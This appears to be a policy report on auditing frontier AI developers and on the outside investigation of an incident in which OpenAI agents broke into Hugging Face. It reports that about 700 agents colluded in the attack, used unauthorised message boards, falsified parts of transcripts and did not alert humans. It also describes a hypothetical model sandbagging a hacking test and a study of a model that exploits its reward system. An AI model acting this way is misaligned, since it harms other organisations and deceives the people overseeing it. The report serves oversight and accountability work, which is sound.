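A developer has many models besides the one it sells, including research prototypes, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions. An audit of that one model can leave the others out. Even a careful audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have missed the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

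Changes in configuration can also make an audit's findings wrong. The same model may behave differently once the company gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or rewrites its standing instructions. An auditor who tests it with every filter on learns little about how it behaves for customers who get a version with looser filters.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to write a program that breaks into a bank, but agree to write a network scanner, a password guesser and a file copier in three separate chats. An auditor who looks only at the model can also overestimate the risk, since a model with worrying tendencies may do little harm under strong controls.

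A company can also protect its secrets badly even when its product is secure. For example, customers may face strict log-ins and usage limits while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without those limits. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, auditors would have to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. Hardware records can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. If the developer's declared projects account for only 70% of the computing power it used, the auditor should ask about the other 30%.

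### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, an auditor sends prompts to a model and reads the answers, much as a customer would. Grey-box access adds some internal material, such as samples of training logs or a version of the model without its safeguards. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, and can retrain the model to see what else it can do. People draw these lines differently, especially for access to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which this report counts as grey-box.

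Suppose a model deliberately does badly on a hacking test because it has learned that high scores delay its release. Its answers look like a weak model's, so an auditor with black-box access would probably be fooled. An auditor with grey-box access might find the plan in the model's reasoning, but only if the model wrote it down. An auditor with white-box access could briefly train the model on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. But even complete access to this model would not reveal that a manager had waived the release check, or that another team was running a more dangerous model.

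In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and the experiment does not show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

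Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets to rivals. Merging companies handle a similar problem with a "clean team", which may study confidential files but takes no part in decisions where those files would give it an unfair advantage. OpenAI tried physical restrictions in a three-week pilot that began on 21 July 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers still found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

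Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them, and the model will then score well without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues describe software that lets an auditor test a model while hiding each side's material from the other, but developers and auditors have tried it only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

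### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The last column of the table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and some internal documents | Private tests, limited attacks on the system, a few interviews | Glaring faults in that system and obvious gaps in its documentation | Possible now |
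| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, plus decision records, samples of logs and staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Automatic monitoring, accounting for computing power, review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
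| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, several independent teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. For everything else, the auditor would rely largely on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that managers followed the release procedure for a particular model, but could still miss a hidden project. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where inspectors have to assume a government may be trying to cheat.

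The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Leading developers could easily afford any of these amounts, so cost is a poor reason for them to refuse an audit.

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. For that review, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

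Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026). Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

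This arrangement is much closer to AAL-3 than anything Brundage and colleagues could point to in January. It still falls short because AAL-3 requires complete access to every model, which the exclusions alone prevent. An AAL-3 auditor would also need a reliable account of all the company's computing power. AAL-4 is further away. Hardware records like TRACE's can help prove which program ran on a particular machine, but an auditor also has to know that no other machines exist.

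The number of auditors is a more immediate limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The whole field has a few dozen organisations, according to an estimate in NPR's report. They often have to hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

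More money should help with the shortage. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But training auditors takes time, and many people who already have the skills have worked for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics and letting developers' former employees join an audit as specialists, led by someone without those ties.

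Until there are enough auditors, audits may reassure people more than they should. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud but the auditor promises much less. A developer could similarly advertise a three-week AAL-1 review of one model as an "independent safety audit". The levels guard against this only if companies must publish the level next to the audit's conclusion and customers learn what it means.

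### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

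Auditors under the old arrangement reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment and how much from the repeat measurements. A second team can also check a chimney reading far more easily than a judgement about an AI developer's safety culture. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings to please a client who chooses and pays them.

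In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An honest audit would have put both sums at risk. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work.

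The audited company still pays its auditor, and many audits remain weak. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Without a regulator, nobody outside the firms would know about these failures. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their credentials.

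AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic says pooled or government money should eventually take over. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, the two companies already had a partnership to train 30,000 people on Claude so they could help Accenture's clients use AI. An unfavourable evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

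METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it acknowledges that access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with developers' employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's position is still better than Accenture's because it has no consulting contracts to lose. But Anthropic chose both organisations and controls the access their work depends on.

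Financial auditors sometimes treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that divided its work equally among six frontier developers would get about 17% of its fees from each. AI auditors could take on other kinds of clients, or developers could pay into a fund and let an outside body assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The body would have to assign each developer auditors with the right skills, which is difficult when there are so few auditors.

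California has started to regulate auditors' independence. Starting in 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that auditors may not check their own earlier work or take on a job if a business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign someone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company within the past 12 months. A companion law, Senate Bill 813, lets the state approve some auditors as independent verification organisations. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. In Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a software trade group objects that California is setting its own rules while national and international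 standards are still developing. Developers could face several overlapping audits, though a basic ban on conflicts of interest is unlikely to differ much from place to place.

### Who may publish the findings

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the results. They found audit reports from 18, or under 5%. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that plays a large part in hiring decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

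The audit requirement is also easy to satisfy. An auditor compares the rates at which the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that ratio and keep using the software. Critics of AI audits fear this kind of box-ticking. A law that required audits of AI developers would also need a standard that a company can fail, and someone with the power to act when a company fails it.

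Frontier developers currently decide what their evaluators may publish. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, can also publish without permission, but Anthropic may require it to remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. OpenAI kept more control in its summer pilot. It received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed.

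Even under Anthropic's terms, readers can lose important evidence. In a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers at least know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means. Some removals are legitimate, since details of a security flaw would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an arbitrator could review disputed removals to limit abuse.

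### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary accord on AI safety. The accord includes four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). It set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

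| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have it assess independently whether the controls work | Hire it by 31 December 2026 |
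| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no date by which their auditors must finish. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards in place, so the auditor may start work with nothing to measure the company against. Each company may then write standards that it already meets, although the six companies have promised to meet regularly and develop common standards.

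The Accord also does not specify what an auditor may see, whom it may question or what happens if the company refuses. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and nobody has to publish anything. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that no federal agency supervises compliance and that the companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments.

Supporters see the Accord as a real change. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". According to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, the administration had previously distrusted outside evaluators, and Sacks had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience". The Mondaq analysis finds it notable that such large companies have accepted the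 principle, familiar from banking and other industries, that managers should not be the only people who check whether their controls work. The Accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law later.

Critics object that the companies are still writing their own rules. They compare this to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, thinks evaluators will lack bargaining power until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. California's independence rules may not help, because they cover audits needed to comply with state law, and an audit under the Accord might not be one.

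In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside security testing. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review a year later that found the companies had made progress on attacking their own systems to find flaws and on cybersecurity, but had more to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. It was unclear how much of the progress was due to the commitments, since companies have their own reasons to keep hackers out.

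The Accord could follow the same pattern, because a company can meet every deadline without sharing any of its auditor's findings with outsiders. A rival deciding whether to slow down its own work would learn that the company had hired an auditor, but not whether the company's controls worked.

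## How an outside investigation works after an incident

Unlike an audit, which can be planned months ahead, an outside investigation has to begin after something has gone wrong, while the company is still repairing the damage. On 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August.

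### The terms

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had published the day before: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test's design had contributed to the misconduct.

OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal services on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But the investigators read almost nothing from before 7 July.

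METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models to analyse the material. METR valued this use at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a general description of its scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text pointed out. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others.

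The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the research prototype behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Six days instead of two

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI selected and supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then selected and supplied about 200 more. The full collection of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day, and the investigators told OpenAI they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

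On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators checked how much the transcripts left out. They picked 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and only three of those came from agents whose transcripts they had. With such a small sample, the true share of attack messages from those agents could have been anything from under a tenth to nearly half. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the share at roughly 30%, so most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts.

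OpenAI then ran a simple search for all the agents that had used the main message board, and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August to read about 1,200 transcripts. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set, although in six cases they could not find the exact action.

The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files in all. From these, they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% took part. The investigators describe one agent that refused outright. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

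OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, which it did not have to offer. Under the original plan, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity.

### What the investigators could not establish

The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry and planned repairs. The investigators did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May, or the further damage agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

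These exclusions left out much of the evidence a negligence claim would need. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report covers the full story, while the outside researchers' 91 pages concentrate on one week. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Their work therefore did little to test the company's account of the early warnings.

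The amount of material was another limit. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Even at one million tokens each, all 1,300 transcripts would take a person about 30 years of full-time work to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

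These tools made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked another tool to review that case, it suggested that the third tool's description might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the act. The investigators did not catch the tools lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also ran out of time to make much use of results from three of their twelve searches of the full set.

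The number of messages and the share of agents covered are fairly reliable, because the investigators could check them by tracing individual messages. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker, since a tool that missed deception would produce the same result. A second model from another developer might have caught some of the errors. The investigators could have kept the transcripts confidential by running an open model on OpenAI's premises, much as Hugging Face did on its own machines in July.

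### A strong precedent or a controlled one

The investigators said the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for work of this kind. OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way and supplied more data when they found gaps. Their report came out only five weeks after the company admitted its role.

Others objected to how much of the investigation OpenAI controlled. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, cited a New York Times article of 3 September reporting that the company dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. Casar (2026), a Democratic representative, complained of "hand-picked investigators" with "supervised access". Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days and no access to the main model, and why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs.

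It is fair to say that OpenAI dictated the dates, but METR had proposed most of the questions itself. The investigators read little from before 7 July, so the remark about a single week is nearly right. The missing logs seem less suspicious than they sound, because METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board and noticed no sign that OpenAI had removed anything. It attributes the gap partly to technical resets that wiped recent records.

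The strongest evidence for the critics came from outside the investigation, and the investigators could hardly have found it in the transcripts they had. According to Blumenthal, researchers later found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts on the hijacked German website. They suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off access.

METR's investigators disclose in a footnote that they worried a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but a reader cannot tell which sentences it changed. The next developer could also cite this case as a reason to choose the dates, withhold the main model and keep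 a right to redact.

### How air accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates plane crashes and some other transport accidents. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires it to investigate civil aircraft accidents and make its reports public. Its procedures are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022).

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
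|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | OpenAI agreed to it and set the dates | The law requires it |
| Evidence | Whatever OpenAI supplied on request | The board can enter the site, copy or seize records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas |
| Tests | No access to the main model | The board alone decides who tests what, and how |
| The company's role | Supplied data, commented on drafts and redacted them | Helps to gather facts under the board's direction and may propose findings |
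| Publication | After OpenAI's redactions | Required by law; the board can publish trade secrets when a key finding depends on them |
| Cause and blame | Neither the root cause in training nor blame was in scope | The board looks for the probable cause and does not assign blame |

An airline must preserve the wreckage and all records of an accident until the board releases them. Since 2024, the U.S. Code has also allowed the board to demand design data from manufacturers so that it can run its own simulations. An investigator of AI incidents with similar powers could have ordered OpenAI to make the encrypted prototype available, then tested how it behaved in other situations. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just attacked another company, so the investigator would have needed a secure facility with no outside connection.

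The board's power comes mainly from the courts. Its maximum civil penalty was $1,850 in 2022, a trivial amount for a frontier developer. But under the U.S. Code, if a company ignores a subpoena, the board can ask a federal judge to enforce it, and the judge can punish continued refusal as contempt of court.

The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates, because the manufacturer's engineers often know the aircraft best. This creates a conflict of interest, which the NTSB manages with rules. A company cannot send a lawyer as its representative, and should avoid sending anyone directly involved in the accident. Representatives sign an NTSB form that forbids them to withhold relevant information. Companies take part directly only in gathering facts, and the board does its own analysis.

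Companies in an NTSB investigation also may not release information from it before the board does, unless the board's investigator approves. OpenAI presented its account at a security conference in early August, while the outside investigation was still under way. It also gave the investigators feedback on their drafts, which led to corrections and to changes in emphasis and tone. A company can propose findings to the NTSB too, but it has no right to edit the report.

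Witnesses also have some protection from their employers. Anyone the NTSB interviews may bring a representative, but the representative may not argue for the employer's interests. A similar rule might have reassured OpenAI's staff, especially after the company dismissed its main contact with METR.

The U.S. Code supports the board's separation of cause from blame by barring any part of a board report from evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Engineers can therefore help explain a crash without helping a plaintiff build a case, while victims can still sue and gather their own evidence. METR's report has no such protection, so a plaintiff could try to use it against OpenAI. That gives any developer in that position a reason to keep the investigation's scope narrow.

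The separation would be less clear for AI. If an investigator found that the decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July was one cause of the break-in, readers would blame whoever made it, whatever the law allowed in court. Keeping the report out of court would also hurt a victim such as Hugging Face more than it hurts a family bereaved by a plane crash, which can usually hire experts on aircraft failures. Few experts could reconstruct what 700 AI agents did, and fewer still without the developer's help. A law for AI could reduce this disadvantage by giving victims the underlying logs, even if it kept the investigator's conclusions out of court.

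The NTSB is also slow, usually taking a year or more to publish a final report. OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, only eight days after METR published. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore have to issue early findings, as the NTSB often does, and continue the slower work afterwards.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had asked for much more than it got at OpenAI. It thinks developers should record every case of serious misbehavior by agents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

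Investigators would be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for behaviour like that seen in the incident. They would try to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded that behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause. One method is to train a model without part of the data and see what changes. For example, if 2% of the training tasks had accidentally rewarded agents for cheating, investigators could leave out those tasks and see whether the new model still attacked outside systems. Retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive, so they would probably use a smaller model or a shorter run, and the result might not carry over to the original.

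METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. The full investigation would be especially valuable to other developers. They could learn from the August report that agents had collaborated in an attack, but not whether their own training methods were likely to produce the same behaviour. Under this proposal, the developer involved would still decide whether to let outside investigators in.

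### Requests for a government inquiry

On 31 July, dozens of groups signed Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which called for an immediate congressional investigation and asked lawmakers to consider independent oversight. On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to publish the logs. OpenAI replied three weeks later, mostly citing material that it and others had already published. Casar called the answer insufficient. Among other things, OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, or whether it had told any government agency about the incident.

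A member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer a letter, but a Senate committee can issue subpoenas. In September, Hawley opened an inquiry through a subcommittee he chairs. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, adds that he wanted internal communications and the leadership's reasons for its decisions. Hawley also criticised the "limited visibility" of the outside investigators. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

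Such an inquiry could fill the largest gap in METR's work, because the company's messages should show who knew about the early warnings and why testing continued. But Hawley also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" If an inquiry is meant to assign blame, witnesses have a reason to be guarded. A committee is also poorly equipped to analyse millions of lines of agent activity, and it may lose interest when news coverage fades.

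Other lawmakers want access before the next incident. According to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Blumenthal used the incident to argue for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he says would require independent audits. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and passage of the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill. OpenAI now supports mandatory national rules that include independent assessments and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

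Compulsory assessments would not necessarily give anyone the right to investigate after an accident. A law could give a public body the power to open an inquiry, preserve the evidence and publish what it finds. The law would need to cover a broader range of incidents than California's reporting law, but an agency that had to investigate every misbehaving AI agent would soon be overwhelmed. A middle course would be to follow the NTSB's rules, which let it investigate transport accidents that involve "problems of a recurring nature" as well as catastrophic ones.

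A new agency would have to draw on the same small pool of specialists as the auditors do. The NTSB can hire outside experts temporarily, and an AI agency could bring in researchers from METR or Redwood in the same way. The researchers would then have a legal right to the evidence and would not have to worry about the company inviting them back.

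## What happens to a developer that fails

Suppose an investigator with every legal power establishes that a developer skipped a month's work on securing its test environments, and that its agents broke into another company as a result. If nothing else happens, the developer has still gained a month on its competitors. The economist Gary Becker analysed this kind of choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will take care if the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability that it will have to pay, p, is greater than its gain from carelessness, G:

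p × F > G

If the month is worth $20 million to the company and it has a 1 in 4 chance of paying the penalty, the penalty must be more than $80 million to deter it. Even a very large fine can be too small. In July 2019, Facebook's share price rose on the news that it would pay $5 billion to settle a federal privacy case.

Companies sometimes act on a finding without being penalized. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in, though no court had ordered it to. But a company that is careful by choice can stop when being careful would hurt its business, for example when a competitor is about to release a better model.

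| Consequence | Who can impose it | How fast | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to change a practice | A court, usually at the request of a public official or a victim | Weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one | For a temporary order, that they will probably win and that waiting would do more harm; for a final one, that the company broke the law |
| Fine | A court in California; the European Commission in the EU | Months to years | A violation; in the EU, one that was intentional or negligent |
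| Withdrawal of a model | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, through export controls | Probably months in the EU; hours in the US | In the EU, that the step is necessary and appropriate; in the US, no published standard |
| Loss of government contracts | The agency that buys the product | Days to months | Often nothing to end one contract; misconduct, on the balance of probabilities, to ban a company from future ones |
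| Loss of insurance | The insurer | Usually at the yearly renewal | Nothing beyond the insurer's own judgement |
| Loss of reputation | Customers, investors and staff | Days | Nothing |

### California's suit against OpenAI

In August 2026, a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the Hugging Face break-in until it showed that its controls had improved, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). States can send such a letter quickly, but OpenAI did not have to obey it.

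California went further. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. On 16 November, four months after the break-in, he sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. One, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its own policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. To win this claim, the state must show that the statements were likely to deceive people. It does not have to prove that the state itself suffered a loss or that anyone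 at OpenAI intended the break-in. Proving intent is the main obstacle to a hacking case.

The other claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that traditionally covers harms to a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm internet users, businesses and public institutions more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California courts have applied this doctrine broadly before. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies liable for creating a nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, and they later settled for $305 million. Still, a judge may question whether the agents violated any right of the general public by breaking into one company's servers.

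The state answers that there is a pattern. It says OpenAI's agents also got into code databases, information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing".

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and nobody has confirmed that all of them were cyberattacks. Some may have harmed no one. The state cannot say how serious they were because, by its account, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

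California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because most of the agents in the attack ran on a prototype that OpenAI never sold.

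The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | One defendant pays | Both defendants pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian customer who saw a misleading statement about safety | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

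The million customers are hypothetical, but a court has calculated penalties this way. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted the company's deceptive communications and charged $1,250 for each.

OpenAI could therefore owe far more for what it told its customers than for what its agents did to Hugging Face. This gives developers an awkward incentive to promise little about safety, because doing so lowers their risk from deception claims.

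The Johnson & Johnson case also took six years from the state's first filing to the appeal ruling. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a fine in 2032 would punish OpenAI for models it had long since replaced. The state could get a temporary court order much sooner, and if OpenAI disobeyed it, the judge could hold the company in contempt.

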